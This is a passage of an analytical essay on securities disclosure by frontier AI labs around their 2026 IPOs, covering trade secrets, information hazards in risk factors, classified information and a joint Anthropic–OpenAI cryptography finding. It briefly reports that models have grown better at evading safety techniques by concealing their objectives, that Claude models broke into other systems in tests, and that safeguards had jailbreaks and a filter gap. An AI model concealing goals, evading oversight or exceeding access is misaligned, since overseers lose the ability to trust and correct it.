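The gain may also have a downside. A lab like Anthropic, which owes some of its suppliers minimum payments, can't simply cut its bill by 30%. It can use the spare capacity to train more or better models, but if customers don't want to pay for them, the lab is left paying for computers it doesn't need. Investors would want to know this, and the lab can explain it without describing the method.

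Labs sometimes disclose such results voluntarily. On 4 December 2026, two weeks after Anthropic's IPO closed, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. He attributed most of the recent progress to better algorithms but did not explain Anthropic's own.

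An investor can use the number to estimate what the computing cost. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $5.20 an hour, roughly what Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX, then 10²⁶ operations take 69 million chip-hours and cost about $360 million. That is under 4% of the $9.86 billion Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. The rest must have gone largely to other uses, such as experiments and serving customers. Anthropic gave up whatever secrecy the number had, but rivals still have to work out for themselves how to do as well with so little computing.

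### xAI against California

California's AB 2013 requires disclosures that securities law does not. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI available to Californians have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering models released since 2022. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the 12 topics the summary must cover, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted material and whether the developer cleaned them. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the law does not require developers to disclose weights, system architecture or the full contents of the data.

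xAI sued on 29 December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its complaint as saying that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The next day xAI posted a short summary that it said revealed no trade secrets. It argued that full compliance would go further and hand competitors "a roadmap", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

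xAI asked the court to suspend enforcement of California's AI training data law against it, arguing that the law took its property without compensation, violated its freedom of speech and was too vague. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. He accepted that datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026), but found xAI's claims too abstract. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI had admitted that many AI companies' datasets overlap. It never said that its own were unusual in content or size, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

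xAI might answer that it couldn't describe the secret without destroying it. But courts can receive such evidence under seal, so a company can give a judge details that its rivals never see.

On free speech, the judge treated the summaries as commercial speech, which the government may regulate if the rule directly serves a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information, but he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point. He also rejected the vagueness claim for now, because a precise list of topics follows the phrase "high-level summary".

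Both sides can cite *Monsanto*. California can argue that xAI has known the terms since the governor signed the law in September 2024 and has chosen to keep selling Grok there. xAI can argue that the law also covers models it released earlier, and that offering a chatbot to the public is ordinary business, not a privilege that a state may grant in exchange for its secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have required cigarette companies to disclose each brand's ingredients. But a list of a cigarette's ingredients is much closer to a recipe than a general description of datasets is.

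The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court had not ruled by 28 November. The duty to publish remains in force. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Her question is fair because the list of 12 topics is not exhaustive.

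Other labs have complied without revealing much. Hattingh, in a commentary on the case, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already released summaries. OpenAI's lists broad sources, such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data, and gives around 2018 as the start of collection. If a summary that general satisfies the law, the law poses little threat to xAI but also does little for consumers. If California demands much more detail, the law will be harder to defend because the required disclosures will come closer to real trade secrets.

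### xAI against OpenAI

xAI has had no more success using trade-secret law against a competitor. It accused OpenAI of hiring its employees and encouraging them to bring confidential information with them, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at about the same time.

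She dismissed the revised suit on 15 June, three days after SpaceX's shares began trading, and this time did not let xAI try again. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former engineer, Xuechen Li, to misappropriate its secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains that the judge did not consider asking a new employee about past work the same as encouraging theft.

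Under the ruling, researchers can take general skills and experience to a competitor, and their former employer may find it hard to show that they took anything more. A prospectus that describes a lab's methods as a lasting advantage should therefore mention how easily people move between labs. The ruling also gives labs another reason to say little in public, because a court may not help them once a method has reached a rival.

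### Theranos, and secrets that hide a failure

Theranos, a private company founded by Elizabeth Holmes, said it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. It refused to let outsiders examine its technology, citing trade secrets. Its own analyser could run only a small number of tests, and Theranos ran most of its patients' tests on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified. It raised more than $700 million from investors before this became public.

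The SEC charged Theranos and Holmes with fraud in 2018. It alleged, among other things, that Theranos had told investors to expect more than $100 million of revenue in 2014, when it earned little more than $100,000. At her criminal trial, Holmes testified that the company had not disclosed the modified machines because it considered the modifications a trade secret. In January 2022, the jury convicted her of defrauding investors.

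Critics of corporate secrecy can fairly object that if a company doesn't explain how its technology works, investors may never find out that it doesn't work. The Theranos case suggests that a company can protect its engineering without hiding such a failure. Trade secrecy could have covered how Theranos modified other companies' machines, but not the fact that those machines were doing the work. The fraud lay in false statements about what the technology could do and how much money the company made. A prospectus must be accurate about both, whatever engineering details it omits.

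A frontier lab's main product is also much easier to check than a blood test. A lab could not hide for long that its main model was useless, because customers use Claude or Grok every day and can switch to a competitor if it does bad work, and auditors check the revenue.

The reply is less convincing for claims that customers can't test. They can't see how an unreleased model behaves, how much a lab spent on failed runs, or whether a model scored well because its developers trained it on the test questions. Keeping an evaluation set secret makes it harder for rivals to cheat, but outsiders then have to trust the lab's own account of the results. When a lab's share price depends on such a claim, investors have good reason to ask whether anyone independent has checked it.

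## Risk descriptions detailed enough to help an attacker

A lab keeps its training methods secret from its rivals. When it describes the dangers of its models, it must also consider criminals and hostile governments, who can read EDGAR as easily as any investor. A warning detailed enough to help investors value the shares might also help an attacker cause the harm it describes.

### Information hazards

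The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this problem in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when people spread true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A company can only address such a hazard by disclosing less or disclosing later, because the information is already accurate.

Bostrom's examples of hazardous information range from detailed data, such as the blueprint for a bomb, to bare ideas, such as the idea that splitting atoms could power a bomb, which was useful to physicists before anyone had a design. He also described attention hazards, in which drawing attention to known facts increases a danger. Even a general warning in a prospectus therefore carries some risk, because it shows which dangers a lab's experts take seriously.

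The risk of helping an attacker is tiny for most sentences and grows as they become more specific. The table sorts invented examples of risk disclosures by how specific they are.

| What the lab discloses | Example | What an investor learns | What an attacker learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The kind of harm | "Criminals could use our models in cyberattacks" | That the risk exists | Almost nothing |
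| Its likelihood and cost | "We see a 1% chance a year of an incident costing us over $10 billion" | How much the risk should lower the share price | Almost nothing |
| The state of the safeguards | "In our latest tests, our filters stopped 97% of dangerous requests" | Whether the lab's estimate is believable | Roughly how hard an attack would be |
| The route | A description of the requests that got through | Little more | How to do it |

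A detailed description of a safeguard can reveal how to get around it. For example, if a lab says which of its products has the weakest filters, an attacker knows which one to target first.

### What the SEC asks companies to say about hacking

The SEC addressed this problem for cybersecurity in guidance published in February 2018. It said companies need not disclose technical details of their systems or weaknesses that would give attackers a "roadmap" for breaking in. The SEC still expected companies to disclose material risks and incidents, along with the financial, legal and reputational consequences, and to avoid generic wording.

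Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which the SEC adopted in July 2023, requires a public company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, unless the Attorney General obtains a delay. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business. It may leave out technical information about its response, systems or weaknesses if the detail would hinder its handling of the incident.

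The SEC's first draft of the rule would have required more, including whether the incident was ongoing and whether the company had fixed it. Companies objected that this would help attackers, and the SEC rewrote the rule to focus on the incident's effects. A ransomware gang still used the rule against one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink. In November 2023, a month before companies had to comply, the gang complained to the SEC that MeridianLink had failed to report the breach.

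In May 2025, five banking groups petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05, and the agency collected the responses in *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking*. Trade associations raised the subject again in April 2026 in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K*. According to LexBlog, the associations want the SEC to rescind or greatly narrow both Item 1.05 and Item 106, which requires companies to describe how they manage cyber risk. They argue that Item 106 gives cyber risk too much weight and that the descriptions create security concerns.

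The SEC does not appear to have changed the incident rule so far. In May 2026 it issued three proposals that would overhaul public company reporting, but Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026) confirms that none was final by 1 September.

These rules don't fit AI misuse well. Item 1.05 covers unauthorised events that endanger a company's own systems or data, so a lab would have to report a material theft of its model weights. It probably would not have to file under that item if a customer used its model to attack someone else, or if the model broke into another company's systems, as Claude models did in tests. Item 1.05 also doesn't apply to a prospectus. A lab that writes about weapons or rogue models in its S-1 can apply the 2018 guidance only by analogy.

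### The SolarWinds case

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. Russian hackers hid malicious code in its updates, and about 18,000 customers received it. The hackers used it to break into the networks of several US government agencies before the attack came to light in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, for fraud.

Part of the case was about a risk factor in SolarWinds's 2018 IPO filing, which the company repeated afterwards. SolarWinds warned that hackers, including some backed by governments, could get into its systems and seriously damage its business. The SEC considered this boilerplate because employees had told one another that the company's security was poor, but SolarWinds had not told investors.

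On 18 July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case, including the claim about the risk factor. He found that SolarWinds had told investors what kinds of attack it faced and how severe the consequences could be, and held that the law did not require "maximal specificity". He wrote that a more specific warning might backfire by "arming malevolent actors with information to exploit", and might also mislead investors into assuming that risks described in less detail were less serious.

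The judge let the SEC continue with a claim about SolarWinds' website, where the company had told customers that it had good password and access controls. The SEC alleged that employees knew this was false. SolarWinds could therefore still have lost the case over a specific reassurance to customers, even though the judge had rejected the SEC's challenge to its vague warning to investors. Frontier labs run the same risk with the many specific claims about safety that they publish outside their SEC filings.

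The SEC permanently dropped the case before trial in November 2025, with no penalty, and said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. No appeals court reviewed Engelmayer's ruling, so other judges can disagree with it. He was also applying fraud law, so the ruling doesn't settle what IPO buyers could claim under Section 11.

His reasoning is persuasive on technical detail, but less so on whether SolarWinds could stay silent about how weak its defences were. A well-protected company and a badly protected one could both have printed the same warning, leaving investors unable to tell which they were buying.

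### The argument for general wording

A lab's lawyer could argue that its prospectus may use general wording and leave out how someone could do harm with a model. The argument would be that such details help attackers, and that investors need to know what the harm would cost them but not how someone would cause it.

A lab can justify leaving out how an attack would work only if the omission doesn't make the rest of the prospectus misleading. The case for omitting it also depends on how much the detail would help attackers and how little investors would miss it.

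### How much the detail helps attackers

Labs already publish a lot about dangerous abilities and the results of safety tests. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, covers models acting on their own, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. For each, it describes the threat and the company's precautions, then assesses the remaining risk. Anthropic reports that testers found "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", or ways to get a model past its safeguards, and that it had effective fixes for all of them. Anthropic could print that sentence in a prospectus without giving attackers anything new, because it shows how well the safeguards held up but not what the testers did.

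In September 2026 Anthropic published a long report on real misuse from the previous eight months. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication and called its findings "chilling examples" of state weapons developers turning to AI. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic hoped the report would help other developers recognise similar behaviour on their own platforms. Detailed risk descriptions can help defenders as well as attackers, though defenders are unlikely to look for them in a prospectus.

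The same report suggests that the most capable attackers would learn little from an SEC filing. They already know that labs are watching for them, they disguise their requests as legitimate research, and they can experiment on the model directly. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, says that an AI assistant, unlike a website, can help someone who runs into difficulties making a weapon. By that reasoning, access to a poorly protected model is more dangerous than most documents about it.

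Some details could still help an attacker. Less capable attackers would gain the most from a pointer, because they may not know where to look. A prospectus is also unusually believable, because the company can be sued if a statement in it is false, whereas someone who reads on a forum that a safeguard doesn't work has to check. And labs choose what goes into their safety reports, so the details they leave out are probably the more dangerous ones.

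The danger of disclosing a detail also depends on whether the weakness still exists. The Next Web describes a gap in Anthropic's protection against biological weapons. From May 2025 until April 2026, the company's blocking filters did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models to help improve them. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out dangerous ones.

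If Anthropic had announced the gap in, say, January 2026, attackers would have learned where to apply for work. Once the company had closed it, it could publish the dates and numbers fairly safely. Software companies likewise generally fix security flaws before explaining them. A lab's good reason for leaving an attack route out of its prospectus therefore often lasts only until it has fixed the problem.

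### How much investors would miss it

Suppose a lab without safeguards would face a 2% chance each year of a misuse disaster that cost it $200 billion. If its safeguards stop 95% of dangerous attempts, and the risk falls in proportion, the chance drops to 0.1% and the expected cost to $200 million a year. If they stop only half, the expected cost is $2 billion a year. At a 10% discount rate, an investor who expected this $1.8 billion annual difference to continue indefinitely would value the lab about $18 billion lower in the second case.

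The investor in this example needs to know how well the safeguards work. A list of every request that got past them wouldn't help the investor value the shares, because it wouldn't show how often attacks succeed. The argument for general wording therefore justifies withholding the attack methods but not how well the safeguards work, although a lab might be tempted to treat both as one secret.

Sometimes the attack route affects the share price. If the lab could close it only by withdrawing a feature that brought in a tenth of its revenue, investors would care a great deal. But the lab could tell them that it might have to restrict an important feature, and how much revenue was at stake, without saying what an attacker could do with it.

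The hardest case is an unfixed weakness that any description would reveal. Even then, a lab would rarely need to be vaguer than saying that its safeguards do not yet cover all use of its models. A lab in Anthropic's position could have written this during the contractor gap. Investors would have learned that protection was incomplete for a known reason, and attackers would have learned very little.

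A filter that stops 97% of harmful requests in testing may do much worse against someone who keeps trying, and a lab could choose easy tests. An investor would want to know who designed the tests and whether the testers had time to adapt their attacks. A lab can usually disclose both without publishing the attacks.

### What Anthropic told investors

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta.

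Nolan reports that Anthropic lists "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks" as forms of misuse and adds that criminals have already used AI in high-profile cyberattacks. It warns that misuse in biology could do even greater harm. According to ABC News, the company told investors that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. This is one of the more informative sentences in the section because Anthropic presents it as a fact about its current products.

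Anthropic is more guarded in its central warning about catastrophe. It writes that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" and others that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. Mowshowitz complains that existential risk appears "only in the passive voice". The complaint is fair, because a reader can't tell from this sentence who at Anthropic is concerned, or how much. Nolan notes that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%.

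An investor would have trouble basing a lawsuit on that omission, because Amodei's estimate was already public and extinction would leave no shareholders to compensate. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) calls existential risk "hard to hedge" and quotes Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, who worries far more about operational and security failures, such as the faulty update that wiped out much of the security company CrowdStrike's market value. Still, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more presumably also sees a fair chance of smaller disasters and harsh regulation, which would affect the share price.

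Anthropic is more specific about the limits of its oversight. It told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". It added that models write a growing share of its code and do more of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. Mills also notes a warning that autonomous work could happen faster than human reviewers can monitor it.

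Such sentences are more informative if Anthropic would have written them differently had its safeguards been much better or much worse. The statement that safeguards "are incomplete" is uninformative by this measure, because it was true while the contractor filters were off, remained true after Anthropic turned them on, and will probably be true of every lab for years. The statement that models have become better at getting around safety techniques is more informative because it reports a change for the worse, but investors still don't learn how large the change was.

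Anthropic describes the kinds of harm thoroughly. It says much less about their likelihood and financial cost, apart from warning that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. It is candid about how its safeguards are trending but gives investors little to measure them with. The misuse warnings name broad categories and no methods. The closest they come to describing a method is the account of the test break-ins, in which a model used a stored password, and that would teach a hacker nothing. Anthropic has stayed well clear of information hazards, and probably still would have if it had told investors more about how its safeguards perform.

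### The warning added in November

One week after publishing its S-1, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), mainly to add its third-quarter results. The amendment also contained a new safety warning. Anthropic said that, based on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, it "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

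Anthropic calls the policy a voluntary framework for addressing catastrophic risks. The version in force when the company went public dates from July 2026. Rijo explains that meeting the definition could trigger extra safety rules, which might cost money or slow releases. Meeting it could also be good news for shareholders. Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI speed up its own development, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

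Unlike "incomplete", this warning passes the test, because Anthropic could not sensibly have written it if its estimates had put the threshold ten years away. Investors can look up the published definition it refers to, and "imminently" gives them a rough idea of timing. The warning leaves out the estimates, so investors can't tell how close the company is to the threshold or how confident it is in them.

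Publishing the warning was probably safe. It might make Anthropic's weights look more attractive to thieves, which Bostrom would call an attention hazard, but anyone able to steal them would already have known their value. The warning shows that a lab can tell investors something specific and current about a severe risk in one sentence without helping anyone cause harm. However, it appeared only 16 days before the registration took effect, in a filing that most readers probably opened for the revenue figures.

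### Long warnings and public harm

Companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks, according to the IPO scholar Jay Ritter, quoted by CBS News. They do so because they can be sued over a risk they left out but are unlikely to be sued for adding another paragraph. But Regulation S-K discourages generic risks and requires a summary of up to two pages when the risk section exceeds 15 pages. Anthropic's risk section is 93 pages, about six times that threshold.

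Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) reports that the SEC's chairman and its corporation finance director consider risk factors too long and defensive. They have suggested a standard set of baseline risks, or some protection from liability. A standard list could remove pages of boilerplate about competition and key staff, but it would suit AI misuse poorly because labs with good and bad safeguards would then use the same paragraph.

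Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects instead that the filing presents AI's harms only as possible costs to Anthropic, even though he calculates that risks take up about 30% of its 240,000 words. By his reading, it mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling, in which people lose abilities because they let a machine do the work. His own register of 103 AI risks records who was harmed. He proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about how its products could harm everyone else.

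The natural reply to Chakravorti is that a prospectus is for people deciding whether to buy shares. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Research, who praises US markets for making companies explain "in a very clear way" what buyers are risking. The law supports this reply, since materiality covers only harm to the investment. Some of Chakravorti's examples, such as a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm and Kenyan workers who labelled toxic content for OpenAI's systems, also have little to do with Anthropic and wouldn't belong in its prospectus even under a broader rule.

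The reply doesn't show that investors got the information they needed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) points out that the range of risks hints at how hard it will be for shareholders to judge the company's potential and its dangers. More pages don't make that easier if most of them describe kinds of harm. A shareholder trying to estimate future lawsuits and a member of the public worried about a biological attack would both learn more from one good measure of how well the safeguards work.

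Chakravorti makes a stronger argument when he points out that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects. Delaware law requires such a company to report periodically on how it has served those people, and he finds that Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort more than results. That report, along with the safety reports that labs already publish, sometimes with redactions, would be a better place than the prospectus to describe public harms. Anthropic would still have to leave out the routes an attacker could use, but it could not cite investors' limited interest in public harm as a reason to say little about the rest.

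## Classified information and national security

Sometimes the government, rather than the company, wants information kept secret, and the company may have no choice. Federal rules forbid companies to put classified information in an SEC filing, even if investors would badly want to read it.

### The ban on classified information

Rule 171 under the Securities Act bars companies from including classified information in registration statements, prospectuses and other documents used to sell securities. The ban covers information that a federal agency has classified under an executive order to protect national defence or foreign policy. The rule's text, in eCFR's *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy*, dates from 1968 and applies despite "any requirement to the contrary", so it overrides the ordinary disclosure items. Rule 0-6, which has the same title, applies the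 same ban to the reports and proxy statements of listed companies.

To withhold information under Rule 171, a company must show it to the agency concerned before filing and get a written statement that the agency has classified it or is still deciding whether to. The company files this statement in place of the missing information, so readers can see that something has been left out. If the agency lets the company describe part of the subject, the SEC receives the agency's statement permitting this for its information. The company may rely on either statement.

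A company that withholds classified information under the rule must still report how the classified work affects its finances. In July 2025 the arms maker Lockheed Martin reported a $950 million loss on a classified aeronautics programme without saying what it was building. It announced other losses the same day, and its shares fell by almost 11%. Shareholders then sued, alleging that the company had overstated its control over such programmes.

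### False entries in the books

Section 13(b)(3) of the Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1977, is a narrow exemption from public companies' duties to keep accurate books and adequate accounting controls. It covers someone only if they are cooperating with a federal agency on national security and the agency's head has given them a specific written directive under the president's authority. The directive expires after a year unless the agency head renews it, and the agency must send Congress's intelligence committees an annual summary.

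In May 2006 President George W. Bush let the director of national intelligence authorise such directives. The section covers only bookkeeping and controls, although some press reports described the power as excusing companies from SEC rules in general. If an intelligence agency secretly bought services from a lab, a directive might excuse the lab for recording the customer under a false name, but it would not excuse a false revenue total in the prospectus.

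### Delaying the report of a hack

A listed company must report a material hack on Form 8-K, but the Attorney General can delay the report by telling the SEC in writing that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and a second can add up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final delay of up to 60 days, but only for national security. Any delay beyond those 120 days requires an order from the SEC.

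If a report were due on 5 March 2027, for example, the three delays would end on 4 April, 4 May and 3 July. The company sends its request for a delay through the FBI. The Justice Department then considers how dangerous it would be to publish the report, rather than how bad the hack was. Publication might, for instance, reveal a flaw that nobody yet knows how to fix.

AT&T obtained two disclosure delays in 2024 after hackers copied records of calls and texts by nearly all its mobile customers. It learned of the theft in April and reported it on 12 July, and in the meantime its shareholders were trading without knowing about it.

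| | Rules 171 and 0-6 | Section 13(b)(3) | Attorney General's delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | The agency that classifies the information | The head of a national security agency, under presidential authority | The Attorney General |
| What the company may do | It must leave the classified information out | Depart from the bookkeeping and accounting-control rules as directed | Report a material hack late |
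| What it must still do | File the agency's statement and report the financial effects | Give investors accurate financial statements | Follow the other disclosure rules, including those for a prospectus |
| Time limit | None in the rules | One year, renewable | 120 days in all, unless the SEC allows more |

The Attorney General's power to delay disclosure applies only to the 8-K. If hackers stole a lab's model weights a week before its IPO, the Attorney General could not use it to let the lab sell shares under a prospectus that omitted a material theft.

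### Classified, sensitive or merely dangerous

The classification standard reproduced in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information* lets an authorised official classify information only if the official finds that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security and can identify or describe that damage. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify information, the official should not classify it. But this instruction doesn't create a right to judicial review, so investors could not use it to challenge a doubtful decision in court.

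The executive order that sets this standard also limits classification to information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. A lab working under a secret contract can therefore create classified information itself. The industrial security rules in the eCFR protect government secrets "developed by or disclosed to contractors".

Much of what the government wants protected is not classified. Agencies label some documents "controlled unclassified information", and export laws restrict the publication of technical data about rockets and weapons. Rule 171 covers neither category, but a company can usually comply with both these restrictions and the SEC's disclosure rules, because no SEC item requires technical details such as rocket blueprints.

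Suppose a lab tests an unreleased model on its own computers and at its own expense, and the model works out how to disable a common type of power-station controller. Publishing the method could do more harm than publishing many classified documents. But the lab can't classify the method, and the government neither commissioned nor owns it, so Rule 171 probably doesn't apply.

One exception is the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts data on the design of nuclear weapons from the moment it exists. The government has long argued that this includes data from private research. The other is that the government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. Neither would help a lab with the power-station problem unless it applied for a patent, which few labs would do for a method of attack.

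### What the lab can do instead

The lab's best first step is to tell the relevant agency. If the lab already has a government contract, it can protect a finding it believes needs classification and send the finding to the agency, which must decide within 30 days whether to classify it. Rule 171 allows the agency to give the lab a statement that the decision is pending. An agency can't classify a finding just to help a company sell shares, and the order forbids classification to prevent embarrassment.

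If the agency declines, the lab can describe the consequences and leave out the method. It could tell investors that a test revealed a serious capability, and that the lab has postponed the model and expects to lose revenue. If even that disclosure would be dangerous, the lab can delay the offering until the equipment's makers have fixed the flaw.

The SEC can also exempt a company from a requirement when doing so is in the public interest and consistent with protecting investors. A lab could ask for such an exemption, but it would struggle to show that investors were protected if it withheld news of something that might halve its revenue. An informal request for silence, even from a senior official, is neither an exemption nor a statement under Rule 171.

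### SpaceX's secret customers

SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its amended prospectus of 1 June, attributes about a fifth of 2025 revenue to US federal agencies, or roughly $3.7 billion of $18.7 billion. The company warns that if it or its staff lost their security clearances, it might be unable to bid for or carry out "certain classified programs", and could lose existing contracts. The warning doesn't include the programmes' names or their share of the $3.7 billion.

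SpaceX discloses more about what it can build. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) describes Starshield, a set of satellites adapted from the Starlink internet network for military uses such as target tracking, reconnaissance and missile warning. Investors learn the kind of work, the total government revenue and what could end it, but not which agency has ordered what.

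When a company reports how much of its revenue comes from one large customer, accounting rules treat the whole federal government as a single customer. The accounts therefore don't show investors how much of that revenue comes from spy satellites and how much from flights to the International Space Station.

In 2024 newspapers reported that SpaceX had signed a $1.8 billion classified contract in 2021 to build satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites. A commercial price loses its protection once it is public, but under the text in Open Casebook, a leak does not automatically declassify information. SpaceX might therefore have been unable to confirm the contract in its prospectus, even though newspapers had reported it. If paid evenly over five years, the contract would bring in $360 million a year, about 2% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Investors probably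 don't need details of a contract that size, but the reports cover only one contract and SpaceX may have others.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic could write much more openly in its S-1 about its dispute with the Pentagon. The company had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

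The dispute was mainly about contract terms and company policy, and both sides had argued it in public. Anthropic could explain it without revealing military secrets, and the rules on disclosing lawsuits and risk factors gave it good reason to. If Anthropic lost the case, it could lose government work and worry other customers who sell to the Pentagon.

The same prospectus could not describe any classified operation in which the military had used Claude. Investors might want to know about such use, because the Pentagon would find it harder to drop Anthropic if it relied heavily on Claude. They can read about the dispute in detail, but they have less information about how much the Pentagon and Anthropic depend on each other.

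### Weak cryptography, December 2026

On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about a finding that raises nearly all these problems. While testing unreleased models "in recent months", researchers at each lab independently discovered mathematical flaws in some widely used internet cryptography. The flaws have always been there, but they don't affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. The labs see no immediate threat to the public.

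The labs did not name the affected algorithms. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". Both labs are moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

The government had already announced the discoveries on 2 December without naming the labs. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the National Security Agency issued a notice calling them "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In a joint statement the same day, the agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. The two assessments can be consistent if the danger is serious but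 will take time to arrive. Investors, however, had little help deciding which to weigh more heavily.

The labs don't mention classification. They describe the restrictions as their own, and consulting the government doesn't result in a finding under Rule 0-6. As a listed company, Anthropic probably needed another legal basis for withholding the details.

No rule clearly required Anthropic to publish this information. The joint statement doesn't refer to an SEC filing, and Anthropic probably didn't have to make one. The 8-K item on cybersecurity didn't apply because nobody had broken into Anthropic's own systems. A company may voluntarily use Form 8-K to report other events it considers important. Anthropic will have to consider the subject again when it writes the risk factors for its first annual report.

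### If the finding had come during the IPO

This question may already apply to Anthropic, whose registration took effect on 18 November, 17 days before the labs wrote of discoveries made "in recent months". The phrase covers both companies, so it doesn't establish what Anthropic knew by then. But if its researchers had found a weakness before 18 November, IPO buyers could ask whether the prospectus should have mentioned it, and their lawyers would first want the withheld dates.

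They would still have to show that the finding was material. The cost of upgrading Anthropic's systems almost certainly wasn't material, since even $500 million would be 0.025% of a $2 trillion valuation. The finding might also be good news for shareholders, because it shows that the unreleased model can do valuable mathematics.

The larger risk is that the government might restrict such a model. Suppose Anthropic expected a new model to bring in $2 billion a month, and there was a one in four chance that officials would hold it back for six months. The delay would lose the company $12 billion, about 70% of its third-quarter revenue, so the expected loss would be $3 billion. That could well be material, especially if the restriction might apply to later models too.

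A prospectus could have covered this risk in a few sentences without naming an algorithm. Anthropic might have written that an unreleased model had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, that the company had told the US government, and that officials might limit the release of such models. If its models had already found such weaknesses, the company could not safely have written that they "could" one day do so.

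Even those sentences might have been dangerous in November, because telling hostile governments that such weaknesses exist, and that AI can find them, gives those governments a reason to search. The labs published almost the same information in December, but only after the government had urged organisations to upgrade. A vaguer warning could have said that tests had revealed capabilities which might lead officials to restrict a model. That would have given investors most of the information they needed while giving attackers much less.

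Anthropic could also have delayed the offering. The government's announcement came two weeks after the registration took effect, so waiting less than three weeks would have let the company sell shares with the main facts already public. If the market had fallen 5% during the delay, a $93.5 billion offering would have raised about $4.7 billion less. The company and its selling shareholders would have borne that loss, whereas selling without disclosing a material risk would have shifted any resulting loss to the buyers.

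### Secrets in a listed company

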